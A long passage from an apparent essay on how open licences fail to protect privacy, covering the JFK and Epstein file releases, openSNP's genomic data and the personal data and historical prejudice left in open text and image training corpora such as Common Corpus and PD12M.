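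Malamud sent formal notices to 32 chief judges. In his account on Boing Boing (2015), several judges thanked him and the courts changed their privacy policies. But he wrote to the judiciary again in *Ongoing Privacy Breaches by the United States Courts* (2015), and in 2022 Senator Ron Wyden complained to the Chief Justice that the courts were still publishing the personal information of tens of thousands of Americans each year (Wyden, 2022). One likely reason is that the rules rely on whoever files a document to remove personal information from it. A lawyer may file the details of a witness or an opponent's child, who has far more reason than the lawyer to check the document but may never see it.

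Public.Resource.Org could check millions of files only because it had them in bulk. PACER, the courts' own website, charges for access. When a senator asked about both the fees and the private information, Duff and Rosenthal (2009) replied for the judiciary and defended the fees as necessary to pay for the system. Fees make it harder for a criminal to collect numbers in bulk, but they probably hinder auditors more, because an auditor needs millions of documents while someone looking for one particular person needs only a few.

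### The Kennedy files

On 18 March 2025 President Trump declassified records on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. The National Archives (2025) reported that it had published more than 80,000 pages in under 24 hours. It said in a statement, quoted in The Journal's *People named in JFK assassination documents are not happy* (2025), that it had released the records without redactions "to maximize transparency" and that some contained the personal information of living people.

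The *Washington Post* found data on more than 200 former congressional staffers and others, according to Good Morning America (2025). More than 80 of them, born between 1930 and 1952, had their Social Security numbers and birth dates published. The Washington Examiner's *Former congressional staffers' social security numbers leaked in JFK files* (2025) reported that some had worked for congressional committees that investigated the intelligence agencies and Kennedy's assassination in the 1970s. More than two dozen other people had applied for security clearances in the 1990s to review Kennedy documents for a government board.

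The National Archives began looking for the Social Security numbers in the JFK documents the day after it published them, according to KSL's *People named in JFK documents not happy personal information was released*. It planned to send them to the Social Security Administration, which would work out who was still alive and issue new numbers. Most people in a dataset can't get as good a remedy, because a face or birth date can't be replaced.

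The Archives normally screens records before it releases them. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told Congress that when the Archives answers freedom of information requests, it withholds Social Security numbers and records whose release would seriously invade a living person's privacy (Davisson, 2025). EPIC says it supports the law that requires the release of the Kennedy records and objected only to the break from normal screening (EPIC, 2025). That position is convincing because a reader learns nothing about the assassination from a committee clerk's Social Security number. Removing the numbers would have taken time but hardly reduced accountability.

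The age of the documents was no protection either. People usually keep the same Social Security number for life, so a number typed on a form in 1977 could still be useful to a thief in 2025.

### The Epstein files

In November 2025 Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which ordered the Justice Department to publish its unclassified files on the investigation and prosecution of Jeffrey Epstein. Unlike the release of the Kennedy files, this law allowed the department to redact information that would identify victims.

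The largest release, on 30 January 2026, contained 3.5 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, according to KTVU's *Epstein files latest* (2026). Todd Blanche, a senior department official, said staff had "redacted every woman depicted in any image or video" except Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, as quoted in OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026).

Within three days the department withdrew several thousand documents and other items. PBS's *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (2026) reported that lawyers had told a New York judge the release had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". The files contained names, email addresses and nude photographs that showed the faces of possible victims. Reporters found other photographs in which the department had covered women's faces but little else, and some that showed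 identifiable women in changing rooms, according to The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts*.

The department blamed "human or technical error". Part of the problem was that searching for a list of names misses other identifying details. Victims and their lawyers sent in nicknames, email addresses and family names, and the department ran new searches for them (Michigan Public, 2026). The department also found a "substantial number" of the faulty documents itself (Fortune, 2026). Even so, victims had to search the files for traces of themselves after the files were already public.

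Republican and Democratic lawmakers who read unredacted files made the opposite complaint, that the department had wrongly blacked out other people's names (ABC News, *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names*, 2026). Journalists also used the release to show that documents were missing (CBS News, *What's missing from the Epstein files?*, 2026). Withholding more of the files would not have been a simple solution, because officials can use privacy as an excuse to hide things, and outsiders can check for this only if they can see most of the record.

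Six months after the release, dozens of files still contained information that could identify survivors, witnesses or informants, according to DW's *Epstein files* (2026). In one transcript, the department had removed a survivor's name from every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. The collection also had two copies of a recorded call to a tip line, and the department had bleeped out the caller's phone number in only one of them.

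DW's reporters had downloaded more than 800,000 files from the department's website by mid-February. They compared these with an earlier copy that volunteers had saved on GitHub, using a digital fingerprint of each file to detect changes. More than 500,000 files had disappeared from the website in about two weeks, far more than the several thousand the department had first announced. Some of these may not have exposed anyone, and the department put some files back after changing them.

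The volunteers' copy let reporters see what the department had changed, but it could also preserve the details the department had removed. DW's reporters handled this fairly well by describing the errors without naming the people concerned, but most people who download such an archive have no editor to hold them to that standard.

Five Epstein survivors are suing the government, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI for themselves and about 100 others, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*. They say strangers have called, emailed and threatened survivors, Courthouse News reported. They also allege that unredacted copies remain online and that Google's AI search tool produces text that lets anyone contact victims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*.

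The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the disclosure was not wilful (Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*). In November 2026 a judge let the claim against the Justice Department go ahead under the Privacy Act, which restricts what federal agencies may do with records about individuals (IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the department broke that law. The department's inspector general opened an audit of the release in April, and in July lawmakers introduced a bill that would let survivors sue over breaches of the Transparency Act.

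### A CC0 tag on other people's emails

A committee of the House of Representatives had published a separate set of papers that came from Epstein's estate on 12 November 2025. Private individuals had written many of them and probably still owned the copyright, because a committee doesn't end copyright in a document by publishing it.

Someone converted that release into more than 25,000 text files and posted them as a machine-learning dataset. An early version of the description page for *U.S. House Oversight Epstein Estate Documents* contained only a CC0 tag. The uploader had written none of the documents and so had no copyright in them to waive.

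The uploader then wrote a much longer description, claiming no ownership of the documents, granting no licence to them and warning that many were probably under copyright. The uploader also asked people not to train language models on the documents or try to undo the redactions. This description was far more accurate than the tag, but a program that reads only tags would miss it. The uploader added no redactions to the committee's, so any name the committee had missed stayed in.

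Other people have since built datasets from this one, and the GitHub catalogue *Epstein Files 20K Dataset* lists some of them. At least one newer collection has text from more than a million files, including some from the Justice Department's releases. If the department corrects a file on its website, these copies stay unchanged unless their owners make the same correction.

### Donors who knew the risks

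openSNP is a stronger case for relying on an open licence, because the people who gave up their rights were also the people who supplied the data. It opened in 2011 for customers of companies such as 23andMe, which test DNA samples that people send by post. The tests read hundreds of thousands of SNPs, which are single positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Customers could upload their results to openSNP with details such as eye colour, and anyone could download the lot.

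openSNP users published their data under CC0, according to Greshake, Bayer and colleagues in *openSNP* (2014). A table in the same paper lists CC BY 3.0, but the text gives CC0 twice, so the table is probably wrong or refers to something else on the site. *Open Humans*, a paper on a related project, also describes openSNP as accepting only donations to the public domain.

openSNP's founders warned users about the risks when they registered and when they uploaded a file. Greshake and colleagues wrote that anonymous sharing of genetic data is "impossible" because a genome is so distinctive. Users could choose a pseudonym, but other researchers had already worked out men's surnames by comparing their Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, with family-history databases. Adding an age and a state was enough to identify some of them. *Open sharing of genomic data*, a study of openSNP's users,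 found that they accepted having no privacy on the site and that some used their real names.

These donors understood what they were agreeing to much better than Justin Wong did when he licensed his photograph of Alison Chang, and each donated their own data. They are therefore the strongest case for treating an open licence as evidence of consent.

### What a donor discloses about relatives

Each parent passes on half of their DNA to a child, and full siblings share about half on average, so a donor's file contains information about relatives who never visited the site. Suppose the file shows two copies of a variant that causes a disease only in people who inherit it from both parents. Barring a new mutation, both of the donor's parents must carry the variant. If each has one copy, every full sibling has a three in four chance of having at least one copy and a one in four chance of having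 two. Anyone who knows who the donor is can work this out without testing the relatives.

Relatives' DNA can also help to identify people, even those who have never taken a DNA test. Police who find DNA at a crime scene can look for a partial match in a genealogy database, which may lead them to a suspect's second cousin. They then build a family tree until they reach somebody who could have been at the scene.

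A donor's CC0 waiver doesn't cover their relatives, just as a photographer's licence doesn't cover a friend who appears in the photograph. Unlike a photographer, who can crop the friend out, a donor can't remove the DNA they share with their parents, because practically all of the donor's DNA came from them.

That does not mean relatives should have a veto. A person's genome is also their own, and if every cousin had to agree, hardly anyone could donate. People often disclose facts about their families, for instance by writing about a parent's illness. Angrist (2014), in *Open Window*, defended openSNP, arguing that adults could accept such risks if the site explained them plainly. The site did so, and its explanation included the risk to relatives. He noted that shopping and using social media also expose people. This is a good argument for letting donors decide, but it implies that their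 decision affects other people, so a donor could at least ask close relatives first.

One family released its data together. *Crowdsourced direct-to-consumer genomic analysis of a family quartet* describes the family's shared policy of complete openness under CC0. But *Crowdsourcing the Corpasome*, about the same family's data, lists an analysis of a mother and an aunt in which the grandparents are "missing", although the two sisters' DNA still contains information about them.

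### Why openSNP's founders deleted the data

In April 2025 openSNP's founders closed the site and deleted everything on it. By then it had about 7,500 genomes, according to 404 Media's *Open Source Genetic Database Shuts Down to Protect Users From 'Authoritarian Governments'* (2025).

The founders gave their reasons in a closing notice (openSNP, 2025). Some researchers and teachers had used the data, but the police had made far more significant use of consumer genetic data in general, and forensics companies had bought databases such as GEDmatch. 23andMe had gone bankrupt, which left the future of its customers' data uncertain. The founders also cited the rise of authoritarian and far-right governments that were replacing science with pseudoscience. They concluded that the balance of risk and benefit was "very different compared to 14 years ago".

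A change of government can make an old data release more dangerous even though the data stays the same. Genetic data can suggest a person's ancestry, disease risks and family ties. In 2011 a donor might reasonably have relied on laws against genetic discrimination, although Greshake and colleagues warned that these laws left out some areas, such as life insurance. A later government can repeal such a law, stop enforcing it or begin singling out people by ancestry. The donor's waiver still applies under later governments, including ones nobody could have predicted when the donor signed up.

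The founders' notice gives no example of a government using openSNP's data to harm anybody, so the closure was a precaution. It took a free resource away from honest researchers and teachers, but any police force or company that already had a copy could keep using it. Bastian Greshake Tzovaras, one of the founders, told 404 Media that he supported preserving scientific data but that "the people come first". The founders could not control existing copies, so stopping new downloads was about the only protection they could still offer.

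For *A survey of direct-to-consumer genotype data, and quality control tool (GenomePrep)*, researchers downloaded 5,790 genomes from openSNP in October 2020, more than three-quarters of the number it had when it closed. Before finishing the paper, they noticed that a few users had withdrawn their data, so they dropped those files, leaving 5,784. CC0 did not require them to check for withdrawals or drop the files.

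## 2024 to 2026: text corpora built only from open and public-domain sources

Since 2024 several groups have built large collections of text, called corpora, to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. They try to exclude any text whose copyright owner might object, and they check copyright far more carefully than the makers of the face datasets or CommonPool did. Their corpora are therefore a good test of which problems remain after a builder has dealt with copyright. The documents in them still contain people's names and phone numbers, and some of the oldest are openly racist.

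### Why developers wanted text without copyright claims

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a recent model may require trillions of tokens. Most developers have taken that text from the web, where copyright protects nearly everything, and argued that fair use covers the copying.

Using copyrighted text became risky. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the consequences. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI, and Books3, a collection of books that many developers had used, went offline because of a copyright complaint. The maker of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it to avoid a legal dispute. When a corpus disappears, other researchers can't repeat the experiments that relied on it. Website owners also began to object. By one 2024 estimate, terms of service restricted the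 use of 45 per cent of C4, a popular web corpus.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked whether anyone could train a good model on open text alone. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size from 2023. A newer Chinese model trained on at least 18 times as much text usually beat both of theirs. Open text can therefore support a decent small model, but there isn't enough of it to match the leading ones. Langlais and colleagues say the same of their own corpus. This shortage also gives builders a reason not to discard much text.

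Common Corpus, from the Paris company PleIAs, combines government documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, computer code, web material and the Wikidata fact database. The Common Pile is mostly English. For *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) started with the German part of Common Corpus, cut it from 112 billion to 70 billion tokens by applying stricter licence and quality rules, and then added more text.

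| | Common Corpus | Common Pile | German Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 trillion tokens | 8 terabytes | 154.6 billion tokens |
| Sources | Six collections, most with several sources | 30 | 41 |
| Licence checks | Relied on catalogues and libraries, with its own rules for some old works | Rejected sources with unreliable labels and checked many sites by hand | Mostly trusted the labels that established institutions supplied |
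| Identifiers targeted | Phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers, IP addresses, web addresses | Phone numbers, email addresses, IP addresses | The same as Common Corpus, plus credit card numbers |
| What replaces them | Invented, realistic values | Labels such as "phone number" | Fixed dummy values |

A fourth corpus, KL3M, has more than a trillion tokens, and its makers are stricter about copyright than those of the other three. They reject even "share-alike" licences, which require altered versions to carry the same licence, and so exclude Wikipedia. As Kandpal and colleagues point out, this leaves a corpus made almost entirely of government documents. Such documents are a safe choice for copyright, but they often describe people who had no say in being included, as the exposed court files and Kennedy papers showed.

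### False licence labels on text

A licence label on a web page may be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues call it "license laundering" when somebody republishes a protected work under an open licence they had no right to grant. They rejected three sources partly or wholly for this reason: OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers; YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts; and a copy of the discussions on Hacker News, a technology forum.

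They put a lot of work into alternatives. YouTube lets anyone label an upload CC BY, so they picked out by hand more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material, and transcribed 1.1 million videos from them. They searched for open web pages with a program that looked for Creative Commons markers. A page may have a marker only because of one borrowed photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. They also built a new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to avoid using one trained on unlicensed text.

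The other two teams were less strict. Common Corpus includes OpenAlex papers and YouTube Commons, which has transcripts of 2,063,066 videos. German Commons also uses both sources, and the YouTube transcripts make up about 9 per cent of its tokens. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, and say they limited the risk by using established institutions and verified platforms. This reliance on the source is reasonable for a national library, but less so for YouTube transcripts, because the uploader chose the video's licence label.

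Kandpal and colleagues also refuse to rely on the collection licences of several web corpora, since these don't cover the individual documents. Similarly, a document's licence comes from its author and doesn't bind the people the author wrote about. The three teams seldom consider this second limit.

### The people in openly licensed documents

The Common Pile contains 40 million pages of American court decisions from the Caselaw Access Project, and 900,000 cases from Court Listener, a free archive. Kandpal and colleagues selected only legal texts in the public domain, which includes these decisions because judges hold no copyright in them. American decisions usually name the parties, and may describe an injury, a bankruptcy or a custody dispute in detail. The people in them often had no choice about appearing in court.

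The corpus also includes documents that federal agencies published on Regulations.gov, where the public can comment on proposed rules. When an agency explains its final decision, it may quote or summarise those comments, sometimes naming the commenter.

Another source is the complete log of chats since 2004 on the help channels for Ubuntu, a free operating system. The logs are in the public domain, but someone who asked about a broken printer in 2005 may well have forgotten what else they mentioned. Many people use nicknames, which helps protect their privacy, though a nickname someone has used for twenty years may be easy to trace.

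People who write on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, are more like openSNP's donors, because they license their own words. But they also write about others. A parent who asks for advice about a child's behaviour can license the question, but the licence doesn't record any consent on the child's behalf.

Kandpal and colleagues describe how they removed personal data in one sentence of their account of filtering. They searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify a device on the internet) and replaced each with a label. They don't list Social Security numbers, which Public.Resource.Org had found in published appeal court opinions in 2008. If the corpus includes any such opinions with the numbers intact, this step would not remove those numbers.

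They also applied it only to the training version, which they published separately. The main release is in a "raw" format, so anyone who downloads it also gets the email addresses and phone numbers. Publishing raw text lets other researchers try better filters, but this would be a stronger reason to publish it if the raw version were harder to get than the clean one.

These corpora avoid some of CommonPool's problems. Their makers chose most sources deliberately, so they are much less likely to pick up a stranger's résumé from an image-hosting site. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a major web corpus, and found that they shared less than 2 per cent of pages. Kandpal and colleagues note that the Common Pile contains few personal blogs and hobby sites, which they think may explain why their models did badly on some tests of common sense.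 The scarcity of such pages is probably good for privacy.

### What 85 per cent detection leaves behind

Langlais and colleagues used Presidio, the Microsoft program that the CommonPool auditors also used, to find the five kinds of identifier in the table. With its standard settings, Presidio recognised only 55 to 60 per cent of the texts that contained a phone number, because people write phone numbers in so many ways. The team then wrote its own patterns for the forms a phone number can take, which raised the figure to 85 per cent.

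For every million texts with a phone number, the standard settings would miss 400,000 to 450,000, and the improved version would miss about 150,000. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, since one text may list a whole office and several texts may repeat the same number. The other identifiers may be easier to catch. Email addresses, for example, nearly always have the same basic format.

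The team replaced what it found with fictitious but realistic values, because a model may handle real phone numbers badly if labels replace every phone number in its training text and it isn't trained on any examples. Invented values also make the real ones that the program missed harder to identify. Suppose a million texts contain one phone number each, and the program misses 150,000 of them. A reader can't easily tell those from the 850,000 fake ones, whereas if the team had used labels, every number still visible would be real.

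But the same uncertainty makes the corpus harder to audit, because an outsider who finds a phone number can't tell whether it is a real one that was missed or an invented replacement. A random, realistic number may also belong to somebody. If it appears in a text about a debt collector or an escort agency, an unconnected person could get the calls. German Commons avoids this with fixed replacements, such as an invalid phone number in the right format and a bank's own test account number. Gienapp and colleagues published the list, so anyone can search the corpus for them.

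None of these methods deals with personal information that has no fixed format. For example, all three filters would leave this invented sentence unchanged because it contains no phone number, email address or account number: "Marta Keller, who taught at the village school until her breakdown in 1998, now lives with her sister." They would also leave it unchanged if her name were removed, although anybody from the village would still know who it meant.

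Presidio can also look for names, but the Common Corpus team did not list them among its targets. A corpus without names would be nearly useless for history, biography or law, and its scientific papers would lose the names of authors whom the licence requires users to credit. In the Wikidata collection, the team turned database entries into simple statements, such as one giving Franz Liszt's citizenship. Wikidata also has entries on many living people, and a filter that removed their names would leave the statements about them without a subject.

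So keeping names is defensible. But Langlais and colleagues also write, "We remove personally identifiable information from our datasets", and define such information as anything that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, which includes a full name. They removed some identifiers from most of the texts that contained them, which is worthwhile but much less than they claim.

### Why German Commons found so little personal data

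Gienapp and colleagues report that their sources contained minimal personal data, mostly in web and economics texts, and that the other material needed almost no cleaning. This could mean that open corpora have less of a problem than the examples above suggest.

It is probably accurate for the six kinds of identifier they looked for. News and cultural works make up 82 per cent of the corpus, and most of the cultural works date from the 18th to the 20th century. The older texts predate email addresses. The economics texts are tender notices from European public bodies, and these presumably list somebody to contact. The legal texts probably contained few identifiers to begin with, because German courts normally anonymise their decisions before publishing them, whatever the licence.

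The team also reports that its last step, which checked licences and personal data together, removed only 0.08 per cent of the text. That figure is weak evidence about privacy. The program replaces each identifier with a dummy of about the same length and keeps the document, so the amount of text would hardly change even if every page contained a phone number.

The clearest example of what the search could not detect is one of the smaller sources in German Commons, a set of about 950,000 comments that readers posted on the website of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper. Researchers worked with the newspaper to collect the comments and released them under CC BY. Comments on the news contain many political opinions, which the GDPR treats as a special category of data when they relate to an identifiable person. Whether these do depends on what else the corpus reveals about each commenter,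 and a search for bank account numbers can't determine that.

Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their methods are "surface-level modifications" that give limited protection, but argue that the age of the texts and their origin in public records reduce the harm from any personal data left in. The argument from age is good, since the GDPR doesn't cover the dead and an address from 1850 is no longer useful to criminals. The argument from public records is weaker, because such records can still contain harmful personal information, as the Epstein files did.

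### Why expired copyright selects for old prejudice

Using only books whose copyright has expired restricts a corpus to older books. When Kandpal and colleagues compiled their corpus in late 2024, this meant American books published before 1929. Most of the public-domain books and newspapers in Common Corpus date from the 18th and 19th centuries.

A rule that admits only open and public-domain text keeps a 1910 textbook that ranks the races by intelligence, but excludes most later scholarship refuting it, which will stay under copyright for decades. Public-domain text also contains many arguments against women's suffrage and much less about how women have governed since. Modern sources such as Wikipedia and open scientific papers make up for some of this, but they are a small share of German Commons, where scientific text is about half of one per cent.

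In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to measure and reduce the prejudice in Common Corpus. Three of them worked at PleIAs and the fourth had been an intern there.

They first tried an existing abuse detector trained on modern web comments, but it did badly on old text. It gave near-certain toxicity scores to a Bible passage about which meat to eat, a French church inscription in capital letters, and a newspaper page that mentioned the army in an article on the census. Lists of forbidden words are no better. One would have removed many newspaper items in which "bitch" meant a female dog. The Common Pile's toxicity filter also used classifiers trained on modern online comments, so it may well make similar mistakes on the corpus's older books.

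### Two million labels from 17 passages

Arnett and colleagues built their own system in stages. They took 2 million passages in nine languages from 13 parts of Common Corpus and had Meta's Llama 3.1 language model score each from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A 0 means the passage mentions a prejudice only objectively or not at all. A 1 means it implies a prejudice, a 2 means it clearly expresses one, and a 3 means it openly promotes hatred, claims one group is superior or calls for violence.

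Most passages scored 0 on every dimension. On each dimension except violence, generally fewer than 5 per cent scored above 0. At most about 3 per cent of the passages in any part of the corpus received the top score of 3. Scores above 0 were much more common for violence, partly because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event, including ordinary crime reports.

These rates are lower than a person might expect from 19th-century newspapers, and they're only as accurate as Llama's judgement. To check it, Arnett and colleagues had people score a small set of passages. They give the number as 15, though their appendix prints 17. All of the passages come from American newspapers, so the team didn't check the German, Polish or Latin scores this way. The team says it couldn't afford to have people verify the rest, and that this spared them from reading a lot of upsetting text.

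The human scoring also contains mistakes. For three of the 17 passages, the explanation discusses an outdated word for a Chinese man that doesn't appear in the passage, apparently because it was copied from the entry above. A report about four drunken Native Americans in a grocery store has a 0 for origin in the written annotations, even though the explanation there calls the description derogatory. The same report has a 2 in a later table, and Llama gave it a 3 for both race and origin. With so few passages, one or two such errors matter.

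Arnett and colleagues say that all the examples they print of passages scoring 3 come from historical American newspapers, but two of them could not have appeared in any newspaper old enough to be in the public domain. One is about a terrorist who was "radicalized online" and recruits on social media. The other ends with a chatbot's refusal, "I can't fulfill that request."

The most likely cause is OCRonos, a tool based on a Llama model that PleIAs built to correct scanning errors in old print. Langlais and colleagues say that on badly damaged pages it may rewrite the text instead of correcting it. If that happened here, some of the prejudice the team measured came from a 2024 language model and not from the 19th century. A few examples don't show how common this is, but they do mean that even a correctly labelled public-domain text may include words that no person wrote.

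### What Celadon catches and misses

Llama took 205 minutes to label 100,000 passages on one processor, so labelling a whole corpus with it would be very expensive. The team used about 640,000 of the passages Llama had labelled to train a much smaller program called Celadon, which did the same job in five minutes.

Celadon agreed with Llama's score for race and origin 95 per cent of the time, but a program that answered 0 for every passage would have agreed 92 per cent of the time, because most passages are harmless. Arnett and colleagues warn about this. The passages that matter most are the 2,565 that Llama scored 3 for race or origin. Celadon also gave 1,641 of them (64 per cent) a 3, but it gave 544 (21 per cent) a 0.

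Gienapp and colleagues ran Celadon on 385,467 paragraphs from German Commons and concluded that the corpus has "only minimal amounts of harmful or toxic content". They assumed that each dimension is scored from 0 to 7, with scores up to 3 being harmless, and reported that nothing scored above 3. But Celadon scores each dimension only from 0 to 3, so no higher score was possible, and a 3 is its label for open hatred. Only the sum of the five scores can be higher than 3.

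Read correctly, their results show that about 1 per cent of the paragraphs got the top score for race or origin, and another 4 per cent got a 2. That is in line with what Arnett and colleagues found. The German team did not remove those paragraphs, but its documentation warns users that the corpus may contain offensive language.

### Warnings, rewriting and the historical record

Arnett and colleagues add up each passage's five scores, for a maximum of 15. Llama rewrites passages that total 7 or more. It writes a content warning and attaches it to passages that total 4 to 6, or that have one score of 3 and four of 0. All other passages stay as they are.

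Each dimension contributes at most 3 points, so the system rewrites a passage only if it scores on at least three dimensions. An editorial that openly promotes racial hatred and calls for violence, but doesn't mention women, religion or disability, scores 6, which the team classifies as "mild toxicity".

That label is absurd, but the team is lenient because public-domain text is scarce and it regards removing too much as almost as bad as removing too little. Filters also tend to remove text that nobody meant to lose. Arnett and colleagues cite research showing that blocking pornographic sites also reduces the amount of text by or about gay people and of text in African American English.

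One of the 17 test passages is a good argument for leniency. It is a newspaper item about John Mercer Langston, a Black politician contesting a seat in Congress from Virginia. It uses a racial slur and confidently predicts that he will never get in, though the House seated him in 1890. The human readers scored it 3 for race and 0 for everything else. Deleting it would remove evidence of the racism Langston faced. Under the team's rules, it would stay, with a warning.

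Rewriting is harder to defend. The team tells Llama to remove every trace of prejudice while keeping the original style and tone. When a passage contains only prejudice, Llama rewrites it to argue against prejudice, and Arnett and colleagues call these results the most interesting. An 1890s editorial in favour of segregation could become an editorial against it, written in convincing 1890s prose.

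This may do little harm when the corpus is used to train a chatbot. The libraries still have the originals, and a developer is entitled to train a model on edited text. But Langlais and colleagues also recommend the corpus for building historical language models, and point out that its records give the year of each document. A researcher who asks such a model how newspapers wrote about Black politicians in 1890 needs a model trained on what they printed. Training on rewritten text that keeps its original date would produce a false and flattering answer. Whoever builds the corpus could avoid most of this problem by marking every rewritten passage and keeping the original next to it.

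A content warning seems the better tool for most purposes because it adds information without removing any. But anyone can strip the warnings out, and it isn't clear how much a model learns from a paragraph of disapproval attached to a page of abuse. Arnett and colleagues did not test this by training models with and without the warnings.

### Is the data "ethical" and legally safe?

The full title of the paper on Common Corpus calls it the largest collection of "ethical data" for training language models. The description is largely fair with regard to authors and publishers, because the team published its sources for others to check and, apart from some falsely labelled works, used only works whose owners had given permission or whose copyright had expired. Kandpal and colleagues claim less, calling open licensing a "substantial first step" and admitting that people who chose an open licence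 may not have had language models in mind.

Langlais and colleagues also write that their release complies with "even the strictest AI regulations", such as those in the European Union. This is partly right, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data, and a corpus like this one makes both much easier.

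The GDPR protects Marta Keller's name and medical history whatever the licence on the text. A builder could still rely on legitimate interests, and that argument might well succeed for an old library book or a published court decision. But the builder would have to make the argument for each source, tell people about the corpus and deal with their objections. Replacing 85 per cent of the phone numbers helps with the balancing test but doesn't make the corpus anonymous. The claim of compliance may be right for much of the material, but the licences and the cleaning don't prove it.

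Prabhu and Birhane quoted nobody who had actually drawn the false inference from an open licence, but the documentation for German Commons comes close to stating it. In response to a standard question about whether the dataset contains anything that might be confidential, Gienapp and colleagues answer no, because everything comes from "explicitly open-licensed institutional sources". They may have meant only that the texts were already public, but they answered a question about confidentiality by citing licences. Later on the same page, they write that the corpus may contain biographical information and government records about individuals.

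## 2020 to 2026: how dataset makers repair, restrict or avoid the problem

Some dataset makers accept that a licence settles only copyright, and have also tried to address privacy and harm. One of the most detailed attempts is Public Domain 12M (PD12M), a collection of 12.4 million captioned images for training image generators. Spawning, a company that also runs a registry for copyright holders who don't want AI trained on their work, released it in October 2024. In *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) cite the Creative Commons fallacy by name as a reason to keep checking the images after release.

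### From 38 million images to 12.4 million

Spawning started with about 38 million images that their sources had marked as public domain or CC0. Of these, 23.1 million came from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, or from sites that gather their records. Another 11.3 million came from Wikimedia Commons, the media library that Wikipedia uses, and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, where people post sightings of plants and animals.

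This choice of sources probably protected privacy more than any later step. Museum curators have often looked at pictures before putting them online, and few people upload personal documents such as résumés to a species-identification website.

Anyone can upload to Wikimedia Commons and iNaturalist, so Spawning waited two weeks between reading a picture's record and copying the picture. That gave the sites' volunteer moderators time to remove bad uploads. Spawning also excluded Wikimedia pictures tagged with restrictions other than copyright. These tags can include warnings about the rights of the people pictured, so this step may have removed some photographs of living people, but only those that a user had tagged this way.

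The team then cut the collection to a third of its size. It left out 8.7 million scans of books, letters and newspapers, which probably removed many names and addresses, though that wasn't the purpose. Spawning's *The Making of PD12M* explains that the team excluded images that a nudity detector scored above 0.5 and searched by hand for other photographs of naked people, but kept artistic nudes. The team also searched for every term on Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs, both in the pictures' records and with a program that matches words to pictures. Finally, it removed duplicates, very small images and the half that another program rated less attractive.

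The checks for nudity and slurs flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the 38 million images, or under 19,000. Meyer and colleagues take this as a sign of the value of trusted, moderated sources, which is fair for nudity and slurs. But they describe no check for faces, children, identity documents or medical pictures, so a photograph of a patient on a hospital ward in 1970 could have passed every filter. Spawning had a program that labelled pictures by subject, including portraits, but did not use those labels to filter PD12M.

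The team also compared the images' web addresses with about 2 billion addresses in its opt-out registry and found no matches. In CC3M, an older captioned dataset, 25.4 per cent of the addresses were in the registry. The comparison is good evidence about copyright holders but not about the people pictured. When Spawning announced opt-outs for 80 million artworks in 2023, only about 40,000 had come through its public search site, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023). The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock. Someone in a museum's photograph of a 1980s street party is unlikely to be in such a registry.

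Even Spawning sometimes uses "consent" to mean the copyright holder's consent. Its launch announcement, *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*, promises to put consent "at the forefront" but attributes the lack of consent in web datasets to "opted-out and copyrighted materials".

### What machine-written captions hide

PD12M's captions do address personal data. Makers of web datasets usually copy the text that accompanies a picture, which is how CommonPool came to include an unconscious child's full name and condition. Spawning instead had a captioning program describe about 29 million pictures, which took eight high-end processors about 18 days. The program received only the pictures, so it couldn't copy a name from the accompanying text.

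A captioning program may still copy a name visible in the picture. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) describes a later dataset whose captions also come from a program. One sample caption gives the full name of a builder from a plaque dated 1777, so the program can presumably read name badges too.

Spawning removed from PD12M's captions the names of artists who were still living after 1954, so that nobody would wrongly conclude that the dataset included their work. It describes no similar search for the names of people in the pictures. The original titles and descriptions remain searchable on its website, and Spawning plans to add some of this information to later versions of PD12M once it has worked out which parts are in the public domain. That is again a copyright test, and the name of a person in a picture can pass it and still be personal data.

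### Search, replacement and changelogs

Meyer and colleagues divide their system for handling problems after release into auditability, stabilization and communication. The system runs through Source.Plus, Spawning's website for searching public-domain images.

Auditability means that outsiders can look for faults. Anyone can view the images on Source.Plus, search them by word or subject, or upload a picture to find similar ones. Users can flag an image for any reason and explain the problem in a text box. Flagging hides the image immediately. Spawning calls the system community-driven, but its own staff review the flag and decide whether to restore or replace the image. Hiding an image before reviewing it is sensible when it may be hurting someone, although it also lets people temporarily hide pictures they merely dislike.

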